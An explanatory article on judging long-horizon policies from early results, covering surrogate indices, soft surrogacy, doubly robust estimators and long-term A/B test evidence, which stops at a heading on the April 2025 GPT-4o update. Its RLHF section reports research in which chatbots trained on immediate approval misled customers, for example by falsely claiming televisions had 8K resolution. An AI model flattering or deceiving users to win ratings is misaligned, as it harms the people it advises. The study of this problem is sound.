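# Validating long-horizon policies with language models

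## What a long-horizon policy is and how language models enter

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with decisions made in sequence, a policy is a rule that maps what an agent has observed to its next action. The agent may be a robot, a trading program or a language model that operates a computer. A long-horizon policy is one whose results appear only after many actions. Validating such a policy means finding out how good it is, preferably without waiting for all those results.

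Suppose a shop can set its prices by either of two rules. Policy A earns 10 a day for 30 days. Policy B earns 12 a day for the first 10 days and 6 a day after that, perhaps because its higher prices drive regular customers away. B leads by 120 to 100 on day 10, but the totals are equal at 150 on day 15, and by day 30 B trails by 240 to 300. B's rule stays the same throughout, but its earlier actions change the shop's situation. An owner who compared the running totals on any of the first 14 days would have picked the policy that earns less over the full 30.

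### Steps, returns and value

Each day in this example is a step, which consists of one action by the agent (setting the prices) and the observation that follows it (what customers bought). The day's earnings are the reward. A trajectory is the full record of one run, here the observations, actions and rewards of all 30 days in order. The total reward of a trajectory is its return, which is 300 for A and 240 for B. The horizon is the number of steps over which the owner counts results, here 30. If the lease ran out on day 10, the horizon would be 10 and B would be the better policy.

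Real shops have good and bad days, so two runs of the same policy give different returns. The value of a policy is its expected return, the average over all the trajectories it could produce, each weighted by its probability. *PERRY* (2025), a method for putting confidence intervals around such values, uses the standard formula:

$$V^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{t-1} r_t\right]$$

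Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\tau$ a trajectory from following it, $H$ the horizon and $r_t$ the reward at step $t$. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. The first day's earnings count in full, the second day's are multiplied by $\gamma$, the third day's by $\gamma^2$, and so on. With $\gamma = 1$, every day counts equally and the formula gives 300 and 240 again.

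The choice of $\gamma$ can change whether A or B is worth more. At 0.95, A is worth about 157 and B about 142, but at 0.9, A is worth 95.8 and B 96.5. In *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, Kevin Murphy explains that $1-\gamma$ can be read as the probability that the interaction ends at the next step. A discount factor of 0.9 then describes a shop expected to last about ten days, the length of B's good spell, which helps explain why B comes out ahead. At $\gamma = 0$ only the immediate reward counts. Discounting also keeps the total finite when there is no last step. Murphy notes that $\gamma$ can be set to 1 when the horizon is fixed and known, as it is for the shop.

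### What it means to validate a policy

*Policy Validation* (2022), a chapter of a textbook on decision making by Kochenderfer, Wheeler and Wray, describes validation as checking, before deployment, that a policy's behaviour matches what people want from it. The check matters because a policy can be optimal for a given model of the world and a given reward, but either of those may be wrong. An evaluator may want to estimate a policy's value, rank it against another policy, or bound the chance that it fails badly. A method that does one of these well can do another poorly.

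The simplest way to estimate a policy's value is to run it several times and average the returns. *Reflective Prompted Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a language model to tune small policies. It evaluates each candidate this way and keeps the trajectories along with the mean. Averaging returns requires complete runs, and for the shop even one run takes a month.

Ranking policies can be easier than estimating their values. An estimator that adds 50 to the totals of both A and B gets their values badly wrong but still puts them in the right order. Ranking can also fail when the individual errors look tolerable. If the estimate for A is 35 too low and the one for B is 35 too high, B wrongly comes out ahead by 275 to 265. In *Offline Policy Selection under Uncertainty*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2020) treat ranking as a separate problem. They give the example of a team that has many candidate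 policies for a recommendation system but can test only a few on live users. The team may want the best policy to be somewhere on its shortlist, or it may care only about how much value it loses if the best policy is missing. Yang and colleagues argue that the right way to rank depends on which of these goals the team has, so sorting by estimated value is not necessarily right.

The average return can be the wrong measure for studying failures. *Policy Validation* replaces it with any score of a trajectory that the evaluator cares about. Its running example is a system that steers aircraft away from each other. The score is 1 if the aircraft collide and 0 otherwise, so its average is the probability of a collision. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) also lists estimating the probability of failure among the basic tasks of safety testing.

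A third option for the shop shows why this needs separate treatment. Policy C earns 320 in 99 months out of 100 and loses 1,000 in the remaining one. Its value is about 307, which beats A, but an owner who would go bankrupt after losing 1,000 should still prefer A. Trial runs offer weak protection against this risk. Twenty trial months of C would show no loss about four times in five, and twenty months without a loss rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, only loss rates above roughly 14 per cent. The choice of summary statistic also matters. *Policy Validation* lists several alternatives to the mean, including the fifth percentile of the scores and the mean of the scores below it. C's fifth percentile is 320, which does not reflect the possible loss, while its worst five months in a hundred average 56.

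### Three roles for a language model

A language model is a program that continues text. It can act as the policy, write the policy, or judge a run.

Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, uses a model to choose each action. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows a request to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The model responds with a command that prints the file. The surrounding software, which engineers call the harness, runs the command on the user's machine, adds the output to the model's input and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a message for the user instead of another command. Each command and its output form one step. The policy is the model and its harness together, because the harness determines what the model receives and which tools it can use.

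In other work, the language model writes the policy but does not carry it out. *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs* (Nie, Daull and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to improve Python programs that play Atari games. Each program receives a structured description of the game's current state and returns a move. The language model edits the code using a record of what the program did and what reward followed.

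A language model used as a judge evaluates an agent's trajectory without acting or editing. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) tests judges on agents that carry out tasks on websites. The judge receives a representation of the trajectory and reports whether the agent succeeded, whether it caused side effects and whether it got stuck repeating itself. If a user wanted one product and the agent bought several irrelevant ones, the judge should flag a side effect, regardless of its verdict on success. A judge prompt in *AJ-Bench* (2026), another test of such judges, supplies an instruction and a trajectory and asks only for an analysis followed by a verdict of true or false.

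In the shop, a model could set the prices every morning, rewrite the pricing rule at the end of the month, or judge from the accounts whether the month was a success. Each role requires validating something different. If the model sets prices, the model itself is being tested. If it rewrites the rule, every revision is a new policy to test. If it judges the results, the accuracy of its verdicts has to be checked, which *AgentRewardBench* does by comparing model judges' verdicts with those of human experts.

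### Prompts, tokens and the context window

The prompt is the text that a harness sends to a model. Software first converts it into tokens, integers that each stand for an entry in the model's vocabulary, typically a short word or a piece of a longer one. The model produces new tokens one after another, and software turns these back into text. The context window is the largest number of tokens that a single call can involve, which Bolin notes includes the output as well as the input. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory, as distinct from the much larger body of text on which the company trained the model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) lists a window of one million tokens and a maximum output of 128,000.

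An agent's prompt usually includes a record of its earlier work because the model retains nothing between calls. Codex, for example, makes every request self-contained. The harness appends each command and its output to the prompt, so each new prompt begins with the old one. The interaction history is the part of the trajectory that is in the prompt.

A policy may also need the past because one observation often isn't enough to determine the right action. Murphy gives the example of an agent in a maze that sees a door. Doors in many places may look the same but call for different moves, and the agent can tell them apart only by the route it has taken. General definitions of a policy allow for this. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) defines a policy as a function that takes the entire sequence of past states and actions and returns a probability for each possible next action.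 The simplest approach is to store the whole past, but Murphy observes that this takes a lot of time and space, and most reinforcement learning systems work with a compressed internal state.

Agents built on language models tend to keep the text of their history for as long as it fits in the context window. *BLPO* (2026), a training method for such agents, uses separate symbols for the complete record of a run up to the present step and for the policy's input, which contains the goal, the current observation and only as much history as the context window retains. Context management (summarising, trimming or splitting the history) determines how the input differs from the record. Codex, for instance, replaces the conversation with a shorter list of items once the token count passes a threshold. The same model may therefore act differently after the same past in two harnesses that trim differently.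 This can make it two different policies, and a validation result for one need not hold for the other.

A long horizon is easily confused with a long context. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, defines the horizon as the number of decisions or actions a task requires, and treats context length as a property of the model. A model with a short context window can work through a task of many steps if its harness summarises aggressively, though the summaries may lose something important. The survey also distinguishes both terms from the "time horizon" used in measurements of AI capability. An agent's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete with a fixed reliability, such as 50 per cent, where length is the time a human would need. It is therefore measured in minutes or hours, whereas $H$ in the formula for value is a number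 of steps.

### The learning loop

When a language model revises a policy, it normally does so again and again. Nie and colleagues call the cycle a learning loop, and it has four steps:

1. Run the current system, for example by letting the Atari program play.
2. Record the trajectory.
3. Give feedback, which may be the game score, an error message or a judge's verdict.
4. Revise the system by placing the evidence in a model's prompt and asking for a better version.

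Then the new version runs. The evidence in the prompt at step 4 is called the learning context. It typically includes inputs, outputs, feedback and the current code, often with background on the task and notes on earlier attempts. The engineer also chooses how many steps of each trajectory to include, a number called the credit horizon.

The learning loop runs over many attempts, and a failed attempt can be useful if it helps improve the next version. It differs from the cycle of commands and outputs inside Codex, which is aimed at finishing one task. The learning loop can contain such a cycle, because the system being revised may itself be a language-model agent. Another model may supply the feedback.

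A validation mistake does more damage inside a loop than outside one. Suppose the shop reviews its pricing every ten days and keeps whichever rule has earned more. It keeps B, discards A, and asks the model to improve on B, so every later version starts from the wrong rule.

Waiting until day 30 would avoid that error but allow only one revision a month instead of three. The first difficulty of a long horizon is that the decisive feedback comes late, so an evaluator who cannot wait for it has to rely on early results. The evaluator can use an early measurement, which statisticians call a surrogate, to predict the later outcome. But the prediction has to be right, and here ten days of takings predict the wrong winner.

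Prompts also grow, because each step adds an action and an observation to the history. An agent that adds 2,000 tokens a step fills a million-token window in 500 steps. Prompts for judges and optimizers grow the same way when they include whole trajectories, and an optimizer may need several trajectories in one prompt.

Finally, a result can depend on many steps. In the training set-up of *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), the last token of the entire trajectory receives the reward and every earlier token receives zero. When a training method spreads one final result over the whole run, the same correct action earns credit if later actions succeed and blame if they fail, as *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) describes. Working out how much each step contributed is the problem of credit assignment. For policy B, the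 total of 240 does not identify the days that went wrong, and the daily figures are misleading because the shop lost its customers during the first ten days, which had the best takings of the month.

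## When early results can predict long-term value

Early results alone cannot establish how good a long-horizon policy is. *Predicting Long Term Sequential Policy Value Using Softer Surrogates* (Nam, Nie and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of two policies that pass through exactly the same states until the last step, where one earns 100 and the other earns 0. If the horizon is 200 steps, their records are identical through step 199, and more runs that stop there would not help tell the policies apart.

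Any forecast from early data therefore needs an assumption about how the start of a run relates to the rest. The forecast is only as reliable as that assumption, which the early data usually cannot confirm.

### Surrogacy and the surrogate index

The best-known assumption of this kind, called surrogacy, comes from medicine. Cancer trials often measure tumour size as a surrogate for survival, which takes years to observe. In 1989 the statistician R. L. Prentice set out a condition under which such a substitution works: once the surrogate is known, the patient's treatment gives no further information about the outcome. Two patients with the same tumour size must have the same survival prospects, whichever drug they took.

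Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, build an estimation method on it that combines two datasets. One is a recent experiment, which records who received the treatment and what happened early on. The other is older and records the same early measurements along with the long-term outcome, but not the treatment. From the older data the analyst learns to predict the outcome $Y$ from the early measurements $S$ and background characteristics $X$:

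$$\mu(s,x) = \mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid S=s,\ X=x\,]$$

This prediction is the surrogate index. The analyst computes it for everyone in the experiment and estimates the long-term effect as the difference between the treated and untreated groups' average predictions. Suppose smaller classes raise maths scores by 2 points and reading scores by 1. If the graduation rate in the older data rises by 0.5 percentage points with each maths point and by 1 percentage point with each reading point, the predicted effect is a 2 percentage point rise in the graduation rate.

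The forecast is correct if three assumptions hold. Here $W$ marks who received the treatment, $P$ marks which dataset a person belongs to, and $\perp$ means "is independent of".

1. Unconfoundedness: among people in the experiment with the same background, treatment is unrelated to how they would have fared with or without it. Random assignment guarantees this.
2. Surrogacy, $W \perp Y \mid S, X$: among people in the experiment with the same background and early measurements, treatment is unrelated to the outcome.
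3. Comparability, $P \perp Y \mid S, X$: the same early measurements and background lead to the same distribution of outcomes in both datasets.

The design of an experiment cannot guarantee surrogacy or comparability. The data cannot refute them either, because no one in the two datasets has both a recorded treatment and a recorded outcome. Athey and colleagues show that the error from failed surrogacy depends on how much the treatment still affects the outcome among people whose early measurements match. If the outcome has no upper or lower limit and the analyst cannot put a limit on that remaining effect, the analyst cannot rule out any value of the true effect.

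Athey and colleagues also tested the method on GAIN, a Californian job-training programme of the 1980s whose long-term effect was already known. GAIN admitted welfare recipients at random, and researchers followed them for 36 quarters. In Riverside, the programme raised the average quarterly employment rate over the whole period by 6.4 percentage points. The team set aside Riverside's long-term outcomes, built an index from 13,725 people in three other places, and compared its forecasts with the average effect observed so far.

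| Quarters observed | Average effect so far (points) | Surrogate index forecast (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

The programme's effect was large at first and then faded, so the running average overstated it for years. Six quarters of data were enough for the index to come close to the long-term effect, but one quarter was far too few. Athey and colleagues then used the hidden outcomes to test surrogacy directly, and it failed for windows of up to three quarters. An analyst in 1990 could not have run that test and would not have known whether to stop at three quarters or six. As a remedy, Athey and colleagues propose a library of indices that have already matched long-term results in several similar programmes.

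### How a good early sign can point the wrong way

A treatment can improve an early measurement that normally goes with better outcomes and still make the outcome worse. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox, and the shop's two pricing rules can produce it. Suppose the owner has records of past months, all under policy A. In ordinary months the shop took 100 in the first ten days and 300 in total. In months when a nearby festival brought in more people, it took 120 and 360. In both cases the monthly total was three times the early takings. Policy B takes 120 in its first ten days, so the same ratio gives a forecast of 360, 60 more than A's ordinary total of 300. But B ends the month at 240, 60 less than A.

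The records are accurate, but early takings were high in the festival months because more people came in, whereas under B they are high because each customer pays more. After early takings of 120, the shop takes another 240 under A but only 120 under B. The pricing rule affects later takings even when early takings are the same, so surrogacy fails.

Another early measurement might correct the forecast. For example, the owner could also count returning customers, and B's count might already be falling by day ten. Athey and colleagues give a similar example from advertising. Clicks predict purchases when the advertisements are informative, but clickbait attracts clicks from people with no interest in the product. Predicting purchases from both clicks and time spent on the seller's website should reduce the error.

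*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that surrogacy can fail even when the early measurements carry the whole effect of the treatment, because a hidden factor may influence both the measurements and the outcome. For example, people with more free time may watch more this week and also be more likely to keep their subscription next year. The records then overstate how much an extra hour of viewing improves retention. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) extends the method to hidden factors of this kind. For the separate problem of having many noisy early measurements, Lal, Imbens and Hull (2026) use regression methods that shrink the weight on each one.

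### Policies that keep acting

A training course ends, and it is at least plausible that its later effects all run through where it left people. A policy goes on choosing actions after the observation window closes. Let $\tau_{0:h}$ be the trajectory up to step $h$, where the window ends, and let $R_h$ be the total reward from step $h$ to the horizon. Nam and colleagues write out what ordinary surrogacy would require of policies:

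$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\,R_h \mid \tau_{0:h}\,] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[\,R_h \mid \tau_{0:h}\,] \quad \text{for every pair of policies } \pi, \pi'$$

After the same early steps, every policy would have to earn the same expected reward from then on, which is true of few sequential problems. In the paper's medical example, a patient recovering on day five would need to have the same prospects whether the treatment continued or stopped.

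Online services face the same difficulty when they make a permanent change. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. It lists persistent treatments among the open problems because they continue to affect users after the experiment, which violates classical surrogacy. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) offers a partial solution. Its method divides time into intervals, projects the early measurements forward one interval at a time, and then uses a surrogate index for the last interval to predict the outcome.

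Nam and colleagues instead weaken the assumption. They compare only two policies, an old one $\pi_b$ with complete records and a new one $\pi_e$ that has run for only $h$ steps. Their condition, soft surrogacy, is:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_e}[\,R_h \mid \tau_{0:h}\,] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}[\,R_h \mid \tau_{0:h}\,]$$

After any opening part of a trajectory, the expected total reward over the remaining steps must be the same under the new policy as under the old one. The two policies may still take different actions and pass through different states. The trajectories include states and rewards but not actions, so the new policy may use actions that the old one never had, such as a new drug.

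The method also requires that rewards depend only on states and that the old policy have some chance of producing every opening the new one produces.

Suppose 50 per cent of patients improve within five days on an old treatment and 70 per cent do on a new one. Soft surrogacy holds if patients who have improved by day five do equally well from then on under either treatment, and the same is true of patients who have not improved. The new treatment's advantage then comes entirely from the larger share of patients who improve early, which a five-day trial can measure.

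### From short runs to an estimate

To see how the estimator works, suppose that patients who improve early have an average return of 10 and the others 2. The old treatment's value is then 6. The basic method has three steps:

1. Run the new policy for $h$ steps on a sample of patients and keep the openings.
2. Using the old policy's complete runs, fit a function $f$ that predicts the full return from the opening. Here it would predict 10 for patients who improve and 2 for the rest.
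3. Average the predictions over the new policy's openings. With 70 per cent improving, the estimate is $0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 2 = 7.6$.

The fitted function may be inaccurate for the openings that the new policy produces most often, especially if the old policy rarely produced them. A weighted version of step 2 therefore counts old runs more heavily when their openings are more typical of the new policy. Each run's importance weight is the probability of its opening under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Nam and colleagues estimate this ratio for HIV patients by training a classifier to tell the two policies' openings apart.

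Their doubly robust estimator adds a correction for errors in $f$:

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{|D_e|}\sum_{D_e} f(\tau_{0:h}) + \frac{1}{|D_b|}\sum_{D_b} w(\tau_{0:h})\,\bigl(G - f(\tau_{0:h})\bigr)$$

$D_e$ contains the new policy's openings, $D_b$ contains the old policy's complete runs with returns $G$, and $w$ is the weight. Suppose $f$ wrongly predicts 9 for patients who improve, which lowers the first term to 6.9. In the old records, these patients' returns exceed the prediction by 1, they make up half the sample, and their weight is $0.7/0.5 = 1.4$. The correction is therefore $0.5 \times 1.4 \times 1 = 0.7$, which restores the estimate to 7.6.

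If $f$ is right, the prediction errors average out to zero, so wrong weights don't bias the estimate. If both $f$ and the weights are wrong, some error remains. For instance, a weight of 1.2 instead of 1.4 would give an estimate of 7.5. In practice, the method fits the models on one part of the data and applies them to another, then swaps the parts and averages the results.

In a small artificial problem, Nam and colleagues deliberately fitted a straight line to a curved relationship. The basic estimator's error rose from 0.002 to 0.914, while the doubly robust estimator's error stayed at 0.008. But they built the problem so that soft surrogacy held, and the doubly robust correction cannot protect against a failure of that assumption.

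### Two simulated treatments

Nam and colleagues also tested the estimators on simulators of HIV and sepsis, observing a tenth of the horizon. In the HIV test, the old policy gives small or large doses of two kinds of drug, and the new one gives nothing wherever the old one would have given a small dose. In the sepsis test, the new policy can also use vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The reward in the sepsis test is 1 if the patient is discharged, −1 if the patient dies and 0 otherwise.

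| | HIV | Sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon (steps) | 200 | 20 |
| Steps observed | 20 | 2 |
| Complete runs of the old policy | 2,500 | 5,000 |
| Short runs of the new policy | 500 | 500 |
| Value of the old policy | 337.0 | −0.178 |
| Value of the new policy | 404.9 | −0.006 |
| Error of the basic estimator | 67.2 | 0.04 |
| Error of the doubly robust estimator with weighted regression | 50.6 | 0.03 |

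The paper calls these errors mean squared errors, but they appear to be on the same scale as the returns. In the HIV test, for example, the crudest baselines have errors of about 404 when the true value is 405.

The sepsis result is encouraging. The new policy was better by 0.172, and after two steps the estimators missed its value by 0.03 or 0.04. Averaging 500 complete runs would have missed by about 0.02. But the method did worse on some other new policies. For the best of these, which had a value of 0.119, the errors were between 0.13 and 0.15, while a baseline that assigned zero to every patient whose outcome was not yet known missed by 0.002.

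The HIV result is much weaker than the paper's description of accurate predictions suggests. Ignoring the new data and guessing that the new policy was worth the same as the old one would have given an error of 67.9, almost exactly the basic estimator's error. Nam and colleagues repeated the test on eight new policies with true values from 342 to 420. If the basic estimator fell short each time, subtracting its errors from the true values gives predictions of 336 to 338 for all eight, so it could not have ranked them. The doubly robust estimator with weighted regression did better on the main policy, but its implied prediction of about 354 recovers only 17 of the 68 points of improvement.

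The weighted estimators correctly detected that the new HIV policy was better, with p-values below one in a million. Such a test can establish that the predictions differ from the old policy's results, but it assumes soft surrogacy and can be highly significant even when the predicted gain is a quarter of the real one.

An appendix to the paper suggests why the HIV forecasts stayed so close to the old value. Without soft surrogacy, the estimators target the value of a hybrid policy that follows the new policy for $h$ steps and the old one afterwards. For HIV, that means 20 steps of the new dosing and 180 of the old. The old policy also took a random action 5 per cent of the time and the new one never did, a difference that continues after the first 20 steps. If most of the new policy's advantage comes late, the hybrid's value may be close to 337 and more short runs would not help. A poorly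 fitted regression could produce similar numbers, and the published results do not distinguish between the two explanations.

### A policy that changes after the window

Soft surrogacy can fail when a policy changes its behaviour late. Suppose the shop has a policy D that sets the same prices as A for ten days and much higher ones from day 11. D earns 10 a day for the first ten days and 4 a day for the next 20, for a total of 180. Because the first ten days are identical, soft surrogacy requires A and D to earn the same over the last 20 days, but A earns 200 and D earns 80.

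The estimator predicts 300 for D, which is 120 too high. Its regression is correct for A's records, and every weight equals 1 because the openings match, so the doubly robust correction is zero. Trying D in a thousand shops for ten days would only narrow the confidence interval around 300. The problem is the same as in the last-step example, except that the difference is spread over 20 days.

Counting returning customers might have revealed the problem with policy B, but no measurement from the first ten days can reveal the problem with policy D, because D does exactly what A does during those days.

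An evaluator can still limit the error with information beyond the early results. If the two policies' expected rewards after the same opening never differ by more than $c$ per step, the forecast is wrong by at most $(H-h)\,c$. For D, $c$ is 6 and 20 days remain, so the error is at most 120. The evaluator has to get $c$ from knowledge of the policy, for example by reading the pricing code and finding the rule for day 11. When the policy is a language model, the change may come from its harness. For example, if a test of Codex ends before the harness first shortens the conversation, the evaluator doesn't see how the agent behaves with a shortened history.

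### Using more of the old records

Soft surrogacy leaves actions out of the forecast. Saito, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2024), in *Long-term Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, put them back in. Their method, LOPE, is for services such as music streaming, where a policy picks an item $a$ for a user with characteristics $x$. The service observes short-term responses $s$, such as clicks and likes, and much later a long-term reward. They split the expected long-term reward into two parts:

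$$q(x,a,s) = g(x,s) + h(x,a,s)$$

The term $g$ is what the short-term responses can predict, and $h$ is whatever else depends on the item. For example, two songs may get the same number of clicks while only one brings listeners back. Ordinary surrogacy is the assumption that $h$ is zero. LOPE estimates $g$ by reweighting old records so that their short-term responses match those expected under the new policy, and estimates $h$ with a regression that includes the item. The estimate is correct on average if surrogacy holds. It is also correct on average if the regression correctly estimates the differences between items for each pattern of short-term responses, even if its overall level is wrong.

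Saito and colleagues tested LOPE on three recommendation policies that a music streaming platform ran for three weeks in May 2023, with about four million users. They used data up to the first week to forecast streams in the third. LOPE's squared error was 10 to 16 per cent lower than that of an estimator that assumes surrogacy. This gain is modest, and three weeks is a short period for testing long-term forecasts.

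LOPE also treats each recommendation as a single decision and does not model a long sequence of later ones. When Nam and colleagues applied it to sepsis, its error after two steps was 0.14, compared with 0.03 or 0.04 for their own estimators. LOPE learns the effect of each action from old records, so it has little basis for estimating the effect of a new one.

*Short-Long Policy Evaluation with Novel Actions* (Nam, Chandak and Brunskill, 2024) uses records of many old policies to evaluate new policies that can take new actions. Its first method, SLEV, learns from those records to predict a policy's full return from its opening states, then makes the same prediction for a new policy. The paper tests SLEV on simulated HIV treatment, with 70 old policies and 40 new ones that could also withhold all drugs. In a simulation of kidney dialysis, 200 old policies chose from a fixed list of doses,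 while 40 new ones could set any dose, including larger ones. SLEV had lower errors than the alternatives when the observed window was short. With 50 of the 200 HIV steps observed, multiplying the latest reward by the horizon also did very well, probably because most patients had stabilised by then.

They also asked whether SLEV could flag dangerous HIV policies early, which would let a hospital stop a trial. They counted a policy as unsafe if its value fell below 100, the level of the worst tenth of old policies. SLEV detected unsafe policies more accurately than most of the other methods, but only 5 of 50 policies were unsafe. Accuracy is a weak measure here because a rule that never raised an alarm would have been right 90 per cent of the time, and the share of unsafe policies caught would matter more.

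A test on batteries shows how much SLEV depends on old records that resemble the new cases. SLEV had to predict from the first five charging cycles whether a battery would last more than 550 cycles. Trained on 41 batteries, it was right for 86.7 per cent of the test batteries. When the researchers kept only the 24 training batteries that had lasted fewer than 700 cycles, accuracy fell to 26.5 per cent, well below the 50 per cent expected from a coin toss.

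A second method, SLED, stayed at 74.6 per cent in both cases. It learns a general model of how states change over time, adjusts a few parameters to fit the first steps under the new policy, and then simulates the remaining steps. This suits batteries because their capacity curves have a similar shape and differ mainly in when they start to decline. It would not help with policy D, whose first ten days give no indication of the later prices.

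### How early forecasts fare in practice

Companies that run thousands of experiments have the best evidence on how often early results mislead. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, used Netflix experiments that compared 1,098 versions of the company's personalisation algorithms with controls. They predicted each version's effect over 63 days using only the first 14 days of data on the same outcome. The industry calls such a predictor an autosurrogate. The predictions led to the same statistical conclusions as the full 63 days of data about 95 per cent of the time.

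That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because about 79 per cent of the 63-day results were not statistically significant, and a rule that always answered "no clear effect" would have matched the 63-day result about as often. The first 14 days also make up over a fifth of the 63-day average they are used to predict. The results for versions worth launching are more informative. Of the versions selected for launch using the forecast, 79 per cent had significant gains over the full period, and these made up 65 per cent of all versions with such gains. None of the selected versions turned out to be significantly harmful.

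Zhang and colleagues argue that missing a third of the winners is acceptable, because a two-week test lets a company run up to four times as many experiments, and it would need only about 53 per cent more to make up for the winners it misses. This argument works for a company that can easily keep coming up with ideas to test, but it is weaker for someone who must decide on a single policy.

These algorithms kept running after day 14, which put classical surrogacy in doubt, but the forecasts still did reasonably well. Other platforms have had similar experiences. Participants in the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe largely agreed that early and late effects rarely have opposite signs, and that a simple autosurrogate is often hard to beat.

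The exceptions they collected mostly involve content quality. When YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" or tabloid-style videos, watch time was down by 0.5 per cent after three weeks but up after three months. When Facebook turned off some of its quality rules for a random group of users, their activity was higher by most measures after one month but lower after two years. The list also includes pricing experiments and aggressive selling in games, which resemble the shop's policy B.

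The reassuring results may not apply to every policy. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce. Companies also tend to stop experiments with very large effects early, so the long experiments that remain are not typical. Participants named new products and radical changes as other cases where autosurrogates can do badly, and a newly written policy for an agent may be closer to those than to an adjustment of a mature recommendation system. Sigerson and colleagues advise running at least a few long experiments, since nothing else can show whether a surrogate works.

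The choice of early measurement also matters when a company designs a policy. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), after the first month of data, estimates from a surrogate index were indistinguishable from those based on actual 18-month revenue. But a policy chosen to maximise revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably outperform the existing one.

Even a surrogate that has predicted well in past experiments can fail once a team sets out to raise it. One workshop participant called this "metric gaming". Suppose past experiments show that users active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60. A team can raise day-7 activity by sending everyone a notification every seven days, but then its old relationship with day-60 activity no longer holds.

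## What happens when a model is trained on immediate approval

A team that sends notifications to raise day-7 activity is optimizing its early signal rather than just measuring with it. The shop example shows how much worse optimizing can be. Suppose other pricing rules follow policy B's pattern, so that a rule earning $x$ more per day than A for the first ten days earns $2x$ less per day for the next 20. Ten-day takings are then $100 + 10x$, and the month's total is $300 - 30x$.

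Choosing policy B, where $x = 2$, costs the owner 60. An owner who keeps asking a language model to rewrite the rule to raise ten-day takings will soon reach $x = 5$. The shop then takes 150 in the first ten days and nothing for the rest of the month, so it earns half of what it would under A.

Using a flawed measurement to compare existing policies can only result in choosing the wrong one. Optimization produces new policies and keeps those that raise the signal, including ones that make the later outcome worse. This can happen without anyone intending it, even if the model rewriting the prices has no information that customers are leaving.

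Companies often train chatbots on immediate approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences. Training then shifts the chatbot towards replies that the reward model scores highly. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) points out that people usually give this feedback during the interaction, before they have acted on the advice. *Position* (2026) argues that such ratings favour agreement and validation even when disagreement would serve the user better.

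### Ratings before and after a purchase

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, built a setting where they could compute both the rating and the real benefit. A chatbot advises customers in an online marketplace. Each customer has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and either buys one of three products or buys nothing. Every product has a price and eight features, which the chatbot can look up but the customer has to ask about.

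The customer's true utility is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that fails the requirement. For a suitable product, it is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so the highest possible utility is 1.

A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated both the customers and the raters. In the standard version, the rater compared two conversations as soon as the customer had decided. In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), the rater received a simulated outcome before comparing them, such as whether the television met the requirement. For each task, the team collected 10,000 training comparisons and used them to train small chatbots.

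When trained on immediate ratings, a chatbot based on Llama-2-7B reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while its customers' average utility fell to −0.71. Because only unsuitable purchases score below zero, at least 71 per cent of customers must have bought something that failed their requirement, and they would have done better to buy nothing. In one conversation, the chatbot said two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. When it was trained on ratings given with hindsight, satisfaction was 0.41 and utility was 0.18, and in the same situation the chatbot told the customer that none of the televisions qualified.

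An immediate rating depends on what the rater expects to happen. The chatbot can change that expectation without changing the product, so surrogacy fails. Simulating the outcome prevents this as long as the simulator does not take the chatbot's claims as input. The simulator doesn't have to be especially good. When Liang and colleagues used the small chatbot's own model to simulate outcomes, utility still reached 0.12.

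The team then tested two trained chatbots, this time based on Llama-3-8B, with 200 people. Participants rated the service after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers learned whether the product met their requirement. Buyers could then return the product, and the regret rate was the share who did.

| Result with human participants | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
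|---|---|---|
| Rating after the decision (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A satisfaction survey at the end of the chat would have called this a tie.

The experiment is good evidence that immediate approval can train a chatbot to mislead, but the setting makes the problem easy to fix. All the training feedback came from a model, and the outcome followed a single purchase that the rater could check against a single requirement. Many consequences take longer. Liang and colleagues prove that if an evaluator sees the real outcomes of the next $N$ steps, the estimated difference between two policies is wrong by at most

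$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}\,(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

where $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest possible rewards per step. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, no policy can be worth more than 10. Ten steps of hindsight still allow an error of 3.1, and fifty steps reduce it to 0.05. A rater who learns that the television has the promised resolution has not learned whether it will break within a year.

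### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

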